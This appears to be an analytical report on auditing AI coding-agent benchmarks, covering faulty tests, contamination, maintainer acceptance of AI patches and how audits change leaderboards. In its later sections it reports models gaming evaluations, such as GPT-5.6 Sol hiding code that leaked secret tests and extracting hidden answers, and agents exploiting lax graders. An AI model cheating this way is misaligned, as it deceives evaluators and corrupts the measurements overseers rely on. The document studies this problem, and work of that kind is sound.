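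These are shares of the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4%. They may be too low, since neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter let through. The groups differed most on lax tests, which engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and agents in 4.1%. An audit that relies on agents may therefore find false fails more reliably than false passes.

Each of OpenAI's four types of flaw usually causes one kind of error.

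| Flaw | Example | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | pylint: the tests import a function by a name that the issue leaves out | False fail |
| Underspecified prompt | SymPy: the tests cover three problems, the issue describes one | False fail |
| Misleading prompt | Table of contents: the prompt shows one leading space, the tests expect two | False fail |
| Low-coverage tests | KernelBench: the grader varies the numbers in the input but not its shape | False pass |

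In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the agent has to write code that turns the entries of a table of contents into lines of text. The prompt specifies a single space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the prompt exactly fails.

KernelBench makes the opposite error, passing routines that are incorrect. In this benchmark, models write fast routines for graphics chips, and the grader compares each routine's output with a reference version's output on random inputs. Zhu and colleagues noticed that the grader never changed the inputs' shape or memory layout, so routines that would break on other shapes passed. After re-examining a published set of routines, they concluded that the share of correct ones had been overstated by 31 percentage points. Poorly chosen inputs can be even less informative. For example, the function relu returns zero for every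 negative number, so a test that uses only negative numbers would pass a routine that always returns zero.

### A checklist for agent benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues examined ten benchmarks, including KernelBench, with their three-part Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They based the checklist on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience.

A benchmark task is valid when success depends on the skill being tested. To ensure this, developers should state which versions of tools the agent must use, clear away leftovers from earlier runs, keep the solution out of the agent's reach, and freeze the environment so that the task doesn't change after release. They should also write an automatic solver to prove that each task is possible, and investigate odd results, since an easy task that agents keep failing may be impossible, and success only on hard tasks may indicate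 a shortcut.

The items on outcome validity depend on how the grader works. A grader that compares text should accept different wordings of the right answer and reject a reply that lists every possible answer. If the grader runs tests, people should check the tests, and developers should measure how much of the code the tests cover. If a model is the judge, developers need evidence of its accuracy. A grader that compares the final state of a system should allow for every correct end state and check for damage elsewhere in the system.

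The remaining items concern reporting. Developers should publish the data and the harness, guard against contamination, estimate how much known flaws distort the scores, and report statistical uncertainty and suitable baselines.

Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten in reporting. On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%, three points less than an agent that does nothing. On the retail tasks, the agent that does nothing scored 6%. An agent that copies the entire database into its reply passes a few more tasks, because for some questions the grader only searches the reply for a piece of text. Similarly, the judge model in WebArena, a test of web browsing, accepted an empty reply when the correct answer was "N/A".

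Faults in a test can also push scores down. Some tasks in OSWorld, where agents operate a computer, used live websites. Changes to those sites broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section and lowered the best open-source agent's score on that section by 28 points.

Each item on the checklist counts for one point, whether the flaw affects one task or a third of them. The total is therefore a poor measure of the size of the audit gap, which Zhu and colleagues had to measure with separate experiments. But several of the tests are quick to run. Running an agent that does nothing takes minutes, and would have shown that a published τ-bench score of 35% was below the do-nothing baseline of 38%.

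### Passes that skill doesn't easily explain

The scores on SWE-Bench Pro are higher than a benchmark with so many broken tasks should allow. A pass rate of 80.3% means about 587 passes. The engineers in OpenAI's audit left only 482 tasks standing, so a model with that score passed at least 105 tasks that they considered broken. Lax tests were the main flaw in about 69 tasks and can explain some of this. At least 36 passes remain on tasks where a good solution would normally fail. (With the agents' lower counts, the remainder is 26.)

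Agents may have earned some of these passes by guessing an unstated requirement from the project's conventions. They may also have looked up the published fix, as Cursor found Claude Opus 4.8 doing in most of its successful runs on this benchmark. Or the model may have already known the fix.

OpenAI first noticed contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its staff had judged almost impossible. One of them concerns Django, a framework for building websites. Its tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which is not explicitly requested in the issue. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the idea that such a parameter might have been added around Django 4.1. The model had evidently learned this in training, from release notes or something similar.

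Strict tests thus increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. If a test requires a name that appears nowhere in the task, even a model that solves the problem correctly will fail unless it remembers the original fix. The pass rate on such tasks mostly measures whether models saw the fix in training. OpenAI reports evidence that models that had seen a problem in training were more likely to solve it for this reason.

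### How researchers look for remembered answers

To see how widespread the problem was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for information about each task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, description, reference fix and tests, and had 15 turns in which it could change its approach. After every turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific information the reply contained. Where the evidence looked strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer.

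All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task identifier, gave the gist of the issue and the exact fix, including the line numbers. GPT-5.2, given an identifier and half a sentence from the issue, produced the condition that the fix introduced. Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function and quoted a comment word for word. The Opus example is weaker evidence because the comment was in the project's code until the fix deleted it, so Opus could have learned it without seeing the fix.

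These examples prove exposure but don't give a rate. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure one in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. Human experts split each issue into pieces and revealed them to a model one by one, from the general to the specific. After each piece, they checked whether the model's answer contained details they hadn't given it. For every model tested, they found clear signs of memory on more than 65% of the tasks. That figure includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which somebody who knows the project well might infer from the issue. On more than 18% of the tasks, the model recalled parts of the patch or its tests, which is much harder to explain without exposure.

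Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, compared tasks from inside and outside SWE-bench to help separate prior knowledge of the benchmark from informed guessing. They gave models an issue and the name of the project, with no access to the code, and asked which file contained the bug. The best model was right on 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On tasks from projects outside SWE-bench, including popular ones such as NumPy and PyTorch, no model got above 53%. General knowledge of well-known Python projects should help about equally on both sets, so the gap suggests knowledge specific to SWE-bench. But the projects also differ in how easy their files are to guess, and naming a file is only a small step towards fixing a bug.

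### Why reading transcripts is not enough

A run audit catches a remembered answer only if the model writes down something it couldn't have learned from the task, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`. The reviewer also has to know exactly what information the task supplied. Chen and colleagues describe a run with no such clue, in which an agent had to fix a Django bug. It listed the repository's contents, searched the right folder for the right pattern and opened the faulty file, as an engineer who knew Django well would do.

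*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) gives some idea of how much transcripts leave out. The researchers tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and looked for statements of rules that exist only in the hidden tests. The model stated such a rule on 9 of 63 tasks while solving them normally, and on 34 of 66 when the researchers started its reasoning for it and had it list the instructions it had been given. The older Kimi K3 did so on one task when working normally and on six when prompted this way. If these counts are right, a reviewer reading the normal transcripts would have noticed the problem on about 14% of the tasks, though the model could state hidden rules on about half.

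A model judge made those counts, and not every case proves exposure. One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, but music textbooks teach standard ranges for the four voices, so the model may have supplied them from general knowledge. Qin and colleagues describe an experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker that gives better evidence. When the experimenters changed a task so that it contradicted the hidden rule, the model kept applying the old rule, which general knowledge wouldn't explain.

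Because transcripts reveal so little of what a model remembers, audited success from a run audit needs a separate statement about contamination beside it.

### How many points does memory add?

Only an experimenter who controls the training data can be sure what a model was trained on. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports such an experiment with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One copy, trained on 15,000 clean examples, scored 42.5% on average. Another, trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six complete benchmarks of mathematics and science questions, scored 53.3%, which is 10.8 points higher. The difference ranged from zero on one mathematics contest to 18 points on another. A copy trained on 1.2 million clean examples reached 61.2%, so much more clean training helped more than training on the answers did. None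 of these benchmarks used agent tasks, where an agent that remembers a fix still has work to do.

To check whether commercial models already know the answers, researchers can only compare results on familiar tasks with results on fresh or altered ones. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) collected recent issues and ran the same agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on both kinds. The agent solved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified, more than twice its score on the fresh issues. Much of that gap may be due to difficulty, because OpenAI had removed infeasible tasks from SWE-bench Verified and the set leans towards easy ones. The agent solved 23.0% of the fresh issues from projects in SWE-bench and 18.9% of those from other projects, so familiarity with the projects seems to account for only a small part of the gap. The comparison can't show how much of the rest comes from memory of particular tasks and how much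 from difficulty.

Chen and colleagues disguised the code but kept the same bug and tests. They reworded the issue, renamed the project's files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. For example, `QuerySet` became `LedgerSuite`. Qin and colleagues instead used MaxxBench, in which Lo and Lo changed the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the newer benchmark DeepSWE and updated the tests to match.

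| Study | Model | Original tasks | Disguised or altered tasks | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |
| Qin and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 |
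| Qin and colleagues | Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 |

(Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite ran only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its drop probably overstates the effect on the full benchmark.)

Odd names could make any code harder to work with, so Chen and colleagues tested the disguise on 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.3% of them with or without the disguise, but that is only 19 tasks, too few to rule out a drop of a few points. The number of actions the agent took is more convincing evidence. The disguise increased it by 76% on SWE-bench Verified, mostly for searching and reading code, but by only 8% on the new tasks. So the disguise removed an advantage that the model had mostly on the old tasks.

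The disguise also removed some legitimate knowledge. Chen and colleagues tested each change separately on three models. Renaming accounted for most of the drop in two of them and all of it in the third, while rewording the issue made little or no difference. An agent that knows Django well is more useful to people who work on Django. But that knowledge doesn't help with a company's private code, which is why Epoch AI questions whether SWE-bench Verified scores carry over to such code. The disguise may also miss some contamination, since a model could recognise a bug from its behaviour alone. The drops are best read as a measure of how much familiarity in general helps, including any memory of the fix.

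MaxxBench has no comparable check. Qin and colleagues did not run any model they knew to be unexposed, so the altered tasks may just be harder.

### New tasks and adjusted scores

Writing new tasks addresses both problems if the tests are good. Datacurve wrote DeepSWE's 113 tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the real projects. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's graders check what the code does and don't require a particular implementation. *SWE-Bench ProMax* still starts from 170 real code changes, but it rewrites every issue description and manually removes tests that are too narrow or too broad.

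New tasks don't stay new once published. Keeping them private helps, and OpenAI has called for more privately written benchmarks. But private tests are harder for outsiders to check, and faulty tests were the larger problem in both of OpenAI's audits.

Qin and colleagues propose keeping the old benchmarks and adjusting the scores. They studied four base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. After answering a test question, some of the models went on to write out the benchmark's next questions with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, an older coding test, along with their reference solutions. When Qin and colleagues counted every reproduced item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four. Two of the others lost less than two points.

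The adjusted score has the same weakness as a count of clean passes, because a model might have solved a leaked problem without having seen it. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.7%, which surely understates its ability to write short programs. The method also works only where researchers can tell which items a model has memorised. For agent tasks, Chen and colleagues needed human experts to question the models about one issue at a time.

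## Would the people who need the work accept it?

The maintainers who decide what goes into a project may reject a patch even if it passes sound tests without cheating, because they also care whether it is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated code alone. In METR's March 2026 study, the most careful measurement of this so far, maintainers' acceptance rate for AI-written patches was 35 percentage points below the pass rate, or 24 points below after METR corrected for inconsistent reviewing.

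### How METR ran the reviews

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx, and one from the testing tool pytest. Their projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The 296 patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. It appears that 265 passed the grader and 31 failed.

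METR put each patch into a private copy of the project as it stood at the time of the issue, and the maintainers reviewed it on GitHub much as they would any other proposed change. They accepted it or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and rated how close the patch was to being acceptable. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written it, though it concedes they could sometimes have guessed.

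METR made two choices that favoured the agents. It deleted leftover debugging files before the review, and it asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to clean up or write tests. METR also assumed that the grader never wrongly failed a solution ($m = 0$), which worked against the agents. That assumption looks optimistic, because OpenAI found overly strict tests in the same benchmark. METR's alternative estimate, which allows for some wrongful fails, gives similar results but relies on a small, non-random sample.

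### Correcting for reviewer noise

Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with decisions their own project made years ago. To measure this, METR also gave them 47 of the original human-written fixes, all of which the projects had merged (adopted into their main code). The maintainers accepted only 68%. Most of the others were close, and the average human patch scored about 90% for progress towards being acceptable.

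METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the corrected figure is 50%. Pass rates need no correction because every human fix passes the grader.

| Average over the five models | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | about 58% | about 58% |
| Maintainers would merge | about 23% | about 33% |
| Gap (points) | 34.9 | 24.2 |

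(METR gives the two gaps. The rates follow from them and the 68% baseline.)

Maintainers rejected about 60% of the patches that passed, or a little over 40% after the correction. METR's "roughly half" is a fair rounding.

Dividing by 0.68 makes sense if maintainers accept a good patch 68% of the time and never accept a bad one. Suppose instead that they accept bad patches at some rate $b$. If $a$ is the share of passing patches they accept, the share that really deserves acceptance is

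$$q = \frac{a - b}{0.68 - b}$$

With $a$ at about 0.39 and $b$ at zero, $q$ is 58%. If maintainers accept one bad patch in ten ($b = 0.1$), $q$ drops to about 50%. METR did not measure $b$ because it had no set of patches known to be bad.

The baseline is also imprecise. With 47 patches, sampling error alone could put the true value between about 55% and 81%, and the corrected gap between roughly 16 and 30 points. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The gap also varies a lot by project. METR reports 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so it's hard to tell whether the larger gap there comes from the project's standards or the reviewer's.

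None of this makes the gap go away. It does mean that "24.2" shouldn't be quoted as if the first decimal place meant something.

### Which rejections show that the grader was wrong?

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. In the most serious cases, the patch failed at its core function, meaning it didn't resolve the issue or had bugs of its own. Other patches resolved the issue but broke something else in the project. The mildest category was poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's standards. A few rejections had no recorded reason.

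Only failures of core functionality and damage to other code count as false passes, because SWE-bench wasn't designed to test style. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* describes many of the rejections as functional errors, so a real part of the gap, though not all of it, belongs in $f$, the share of passes that an audit overturns.

The mix of problems also differs between models, which an acceptance rate alone would not show. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core failures among its passes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

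Even the functional rejections may be wrong in some cases, because the maintainers judged the patches by reading them. They couldn't run the project's automated checks, which no longer work on such old versions of the code. Developers also disagree about correctness, not only taste. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cites a study in which five reviewers were unanimous on only 118 of 189 patches.

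A narrower question, whether the repair is complete, gave a much lower figure in *SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark of security repairs. Two model judges rated each patch against a reference fix, and a security expert reviewed the patch if their ratings differed by more than 20 points out of 100. The expert found 8 of the 100 test-passing patches incomplete. The true number may be higher because the expert never saw the patches on which the judges agreed, and the tasks and models differ from METR's. Still, asking whether a repair is complete is not the same as asking whether you would merge it.

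### What the study says about newer models

METR doesn't claim that agents are unable to write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a first review. Better prompts might fix many of the style problems. The study also covers a single benchmark and harness, and its newest model is from 2025.

The evidence that the gap is widening is weak. After the correction, acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap narrowed for scikit-learn.

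The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* goes further, arguing that acceptance rates didn't improve at all. It fits several statistical models to METR's acceptance data, leaving out one point at a time and predicting it from the others. A flat line had a smaller prediction error (0.0100) than a rising one (0.0129), and the post concludes that language models had not become better programmers for over a year.

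Five points are far too few to support that conclusion. A slope estimated from four points is so unstable that a flat line can easily predict better even when there is real growth. People replying to *Are LLMs not getting better?* on the forum LessWrong also noted that METR's series mixes flagship models with cheaper ones and stops before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, where many users noticed a jump. The reanalysis does show that METR's data can settle little about the trend.

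The size of the gap matters more for forecasts that convert benchmark scores into a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the grader's verdicts and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers'. Both numbers involve some extrapolation because SWE-bench Verified has a narrow range of task lengths, but METR considers the large difference between them robust.

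Nobody appears to have repeated the study with working maintainers and 2026 models. The closest substitutes are benchmarks with maintainers' standards built into the grader.

### FrontierCode puts the maintainer's standards into the grader

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, launched FrontierCode in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 maintainers wrote for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainer listed criteria for each task and marked some as blockers, which a patch must meet before they would merge it. A patch passes if it meets all the blockers. Its score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets, or zero if it fails any blocker.

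Ordinary tests check whether the patch works. Other checks run the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail, or limit which files the patch may touch. A model judges qualities like readability. To avoid the pylint problem, another model can adapt the tests to the function names the agent chose.

One task asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints every warning in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and printed the others directly to the error output. The user sees the same text, but the patch still fails, because if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its output, only the first line will go to the new destination. Most maintainers would probably ask for every line to use the function, but no test of the program's current behaviour could justify rejecting the patch.

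FrontierCode 2.0, released in October, has 43% more blockers and puts more weight on "thoroughness". Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives the example of a bug that the prompt mentions in one place but that also exists in similar code, where a thorough agent fixes both. Expecting both fixes is close to what OpenAI counted as a flaw in the SymPy task, where hidden tests covered problems the issue left out. The defence is that an agent can find the second bug by reading the code, and users want it to. But someone has to decide what an agent could reasonably have inferred, and maintainers will disagree about that.

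Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score on version 2.0, at 45.5%. This score can't be compared directly with METR's acceptance rates, because a patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for style. The pass rate must be at least as high as the score.

FrontierCode also lacks the most valuable part of METR's work, a blind review of finished patches. Lu and colleagues assert that maintainers would approve any patch that meets the criteria, but they don't report testing this. They do report checking the grader's errors, but they describe the result both as an 81% lower rate of false passes than SWE-Bench Pro and as 81% fewer wrong verdicts of either kind than other leading benchmarks, which are different claims. The tasks are private, so outsiders can't check either claim.

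Cognition has an obvious interest in the results. It trains its own coding models, and Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) say in *SWE-1.7* that it applies its principles of good software engineering both in FrontierCode and in training. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) opens with the model's 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, within a point of a much more expensive Anthropic model. Cognition is also a customer of Anthropic, which promotes Claude Fable 5 with FrontierCode results in *Working at the frontier*. The benchmark may well favour the kind of code Cognition likes, but it doesn't look rigged, since Cognition published version 2.0 even though it cut SWE-2's score to 23.9%, the second-largest drop among the eight models Cognition lists.

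### Acceptance needs its own name

Real merge decisions are a poor guide to whether a patch works. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 fixes that agents had proposed to make open-source programs faster or less wasteful. They re-ran 30 that maintainers had merged, which aren't a random sample because all 30 had changed a test. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse.

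Acceptance also depended on the agent's track record with the project. Projects merged 70% of fixes from agents with a strong record and 31–37% from agents with little or none, while the features of the fixes' content that Qi and colleagues coded differed little between merged and rejected fixes. METR's blind review removes most of the effect of track record, so it measures the patch itself better but reflects how projects decide less faithfully.

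"A maintainer would merge it" shouldn't be reported as audited success without further explanation, because a maintainer can reject a correct patch or accept a wrong one. The separate figure could reasonably be called "acceptance rate". Snorkel AI, a company that builds AI evaluations and data, already makes this split in *Senior SWE-Bench*, a benchmark modelled on the work of senior engineers. Its "basic solve rate" counts runs that pass all the tests, and its "tasteful solve rate" counts those that also pass every quality check. On Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard, GPT-5.4 has a basic solve rate of 41.1% and a tasteful solve rate of 16.8%. A reader who saw only the 16.8% might conclude that the model's code rarely works.

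The objection to a separate name is that real tasks come with unstated standards. Someone who asks for a bug fix in a large project also wants code the project can maintain, and an agent that ignores this has arguably not done the job. That's a good reason to measure acceptance, and for many buyers it will be the more useful number. But whether a style fault counts as failing the task should depend on what the agent was given. FrontierCode gives agents the project's testing, formatting and style rules along with the task, so an agent that breaks them fails the task it was given. METR's agents were working on a benchmark that rewarded passing tests, and METR excused them for leaving out new tests because nobody had asked for any. It would be inconsistent to excuse that and then count a style fault as a false pass when nobody had asked for that style.

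## Does an audit change which agent looks best?

Repairing a benchmark's faulty tasks tends to leave the broad order of agents intact. When the maintainers of Terminal-Bench repaired nearly a third of its tasks, the order of 19 agents stayed almost the same. Reviewing individual runs for cheating can reverse that order, because some agents cheat far more than others. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's measured ability varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR scored its cheating. Pass rates still rank agents well if the grader's errors affect every agent to a similar degree.

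### When the order reverses

Suppose agent X passes 80% of its runs and auditors overturn a quarter of those passes. Its audited success is 60%. Agent Y passes 74% and auditors overturn one pass in twenty, which leaves 70.3%. X led by six points before the audit and trails by about ten after it. (The example ignores false fails.)

In general, if X has the higher pass rate, the audit reverses the order when

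$$\frac{1 - f_Y}{1 - f_X} > \frac{P_X}{P_Y}$$

where $P$ is an agent's pass rate and $f$ is the share of its passes that auditors overturn. In the example, the left side is 1.27 and the right side is 1.08. With Y's $f$ fixed at 5%, X loses its lead once its own $f$ exceeds about 12%. Differences of this size do occur. Datacurve's review of SWE-bench Pro put the share of passes that drew on the repository's history at about 25% for one model and zero for two others.

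If both agents have the same $f$, the order can't reverse. Adding false fails doesn't change this as long as the share of fails that auditors reverse, $m$, is also the same for both. Audited success is then

$$A = m + P(1 - f - m)$$

which rises with $P$ whenever $f$ and $m$ add up to less than one. The lead does shrink, though. With $f$ at 15% and $m$ at 20%, a six-point lead in pass rate becomes a 3.9-point lead in audited success. So equal error rates preserve the ranking but exaggerate the distance between agents.

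False passes raise an agent's pass rate, so agents with many of them will tend to rank near the top of a leaderboard. This is a reason to be more suspicious of the leader's pass rate than of the average agent's.

Leaders are also often so close that a couple of wrong verdicts could decide the order. On Terminal-Bench's leaderboard in mid-2026, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness scored 83.4% (±2.2) and Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code scored 83.1% (±2.0). With five attempts at each of 89 tasks, they differed by one pass in 445 runs. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), which compares models in the same harness, had Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.64% and GPT-6 Astra at 87.27% in October. Those figures are consistent with three attempts at each task and a difference of one pass. In either comparison, the order would reverse if an audit overturned two more passes for the leader than for the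 runner-up. Chance alone could also have decided which came first.

### Terminal-Bench after its repairs

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that agent rankings stay stable after an audit. It describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in which AI agents gathered user reports and earlier transcripts, looked for defects and proposed repairs. Other checks ran each task's reference solution, and the maintainers decided which repairs to accept. The audit found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks, and the repaired set was released as Terminal-Bench 2.1.

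The instructions and tests disagreed in 16 tasks. Twelve tasks had "drifted", meaning that something external, such as a software package or website, had changed since the benchmark's release. Eight tasks had unsuitable environments, often with too little memory or time even for the reference solution. Some tasks had more than one kind of defect.

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents (each a model paired with a harness) on both versions, and most scored higher on the repaired one. The largest gain was 12.1 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, according to Terminal-Bench's release post. Much of the improvement came from a few tasks whose tests had rejected valid work. The average pass rate on one of them, which requires a single file that works as both C and Python, rose from 5% to 80%. Five such tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks.

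Other repairs removed false passes. On a document layout task, the grader accepted bad output because a broken environment had left it without the correct text to compare against. The pass rate fell from 53% to 37% after the repair.

The agents nevertheless finished in nearly the same order. To measure this, Buchanan and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares each agent's place in one list with its place in the other. If $d_i$ is the number of places agent $i$ moved and $n$ is the number of agents, then without ties

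$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The value is 1 if the two orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For Terminal-Bench, it was 0.958, with a 95% interval from 0.881 to 0.979. No agent moved more than three places.

The leader can change even when the correlation is that high. If the top two of 19 agents swapped places and no other agent moved, the correlation would be 0.998. If the leader fell to seventh and the six agents behind it each moved up one place, the correlation would be 0.963, which is still higher than the one Buchanan and colleagues found. The statistic weights a move at the top the same as an equal move in the middle, but most readers of a leaderboard care mainly about the top.

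Whether an audit changes which agent looks best also depends on which agents are compared. The 19 ranged from agents scoring under 40% to leading commercial products, and no plausible repair would put the weakest ahead of the strongest. Comparing only the best five would be a harder test of whether the ranking holds. In a conference abstract on the same audit, Buchanan, Linderman and Re call the ranking stable, but the full paper adds that comparisons between closely ranked agents can depend on the version of the benchmark.

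The repairs also helped some agents more than others. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 climbed three places because it gained over seven points more than the overall trend would predict. The two weakest agents lost accuracy. Buchanan and colleagues point out that 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, so making them solvable did little for agents that rarely solve hard tasks.

One clear reversal appeared when agents had up to 32 times the normal time limit and were scored by how many tasks they solved at least once. GLM 5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, solved eight more tasks on the repaired version and overtook GPT 5.4, whose count barely changed.

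The longer time limit also changed how the agents compared, in a way that reviewing verdicts would not correct. At the standard limit, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own harness. Most of that gap disappeared with more time, so Terminus-2's lower score was mainly due to slowness. Running out of time is a true fail under the benchmark's rules, but someone who can wait longer might rank the agents differently.

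The way maintainers repair a task can also favour some agents. Z.ai's earlier repaired version of Terminal-Bench 2.0 adapted the environments to Claude Code. In five tasks, Z.ai added a note to tell agents that they couldn't process images and should find another way to read them, which needlessly handicaps models that can process images. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has no harness-specific changes.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

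METR reports an agent's ability as a 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which the agent succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR usually pays skilled people to do the tasks and averages their successful times. It then has the agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form

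$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off with length, and $h$ is the time horizon. A horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR already audits the runs behind this figure. Models and keyword searches flag possible cheating, staff look for more by hand, and several people review the flagged runs. Runs with confirmed cheating normally count as failures.

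In June 2026, METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR published the model's time horizon under three scoring rules.

| Runs with cheating count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
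|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR drops them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The middle interval extends up to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

The results differ so much because the suite has few very long tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. The horizon $h$ is the task length at which the fitted success rate falls to one half. If an agent appears to pass most of the longest tasks, the curve doesn't fall that far within the range of the data, so $h$ is an extrapolation, and a few changed verdicts on long tasks can alter it greatly.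 This matters in practice because METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes cheating in apparently successful runs on long tasks.

Each scoring rule assumes something about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes it would have failed them all, but Dreadnode and Cursor both found models that could solve many of the tasks they had cheated on. The 11.3 hours this rule produces is therefore closer to a lower bound than a best estimate. Counting the runs as successes assumes the model could have done all of them honestly, which is at least as hard to believe.

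Dropping the runs assumes that the remaining runs are typical, which they probably aren't if the model cheats most when honest work is hardest. It also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

The rules also rank GPT-5.6 Sol very differently against its competitors. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts 11.3 hours about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, the model would be far ahead of both. The 270-hour comparison isn't quite fair, because METR had counted the other models' cheating as failure. The 11.3-hour comparison is also uncertain, because Metavert gives an early version of Mythos at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours that overlaps most of GPT-5.6 Sol's interval.

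In a smaller case, the treatment of cheating may have changed the order of two agents. Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* that GPT-5.4 had a horizon of 5.7 hours when cheating counted as failure and about 13 hours when it counted as success. Claude Opus 4.6 had about 12 hours, so GPT-5.4 would be well behind under the first rule and slightly ahead under the second. Smith's article is AI-generated and relies on an observer's account of METR's results, so it is weak evidence on its own.

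### Repairing tasks and reviewing runs

The Terminal-Bench and METR results are compatible because the auditors changed different things. Repairing a task changes it for every agent. Some agents benefit more than others, but all face the same tests, and an agent gains only by doing work that the old grader would have rejected. METR's run reviews change the scores of only the agents that cheated. A run review finds exactly the differences in $f$ that can reverse a ranking.

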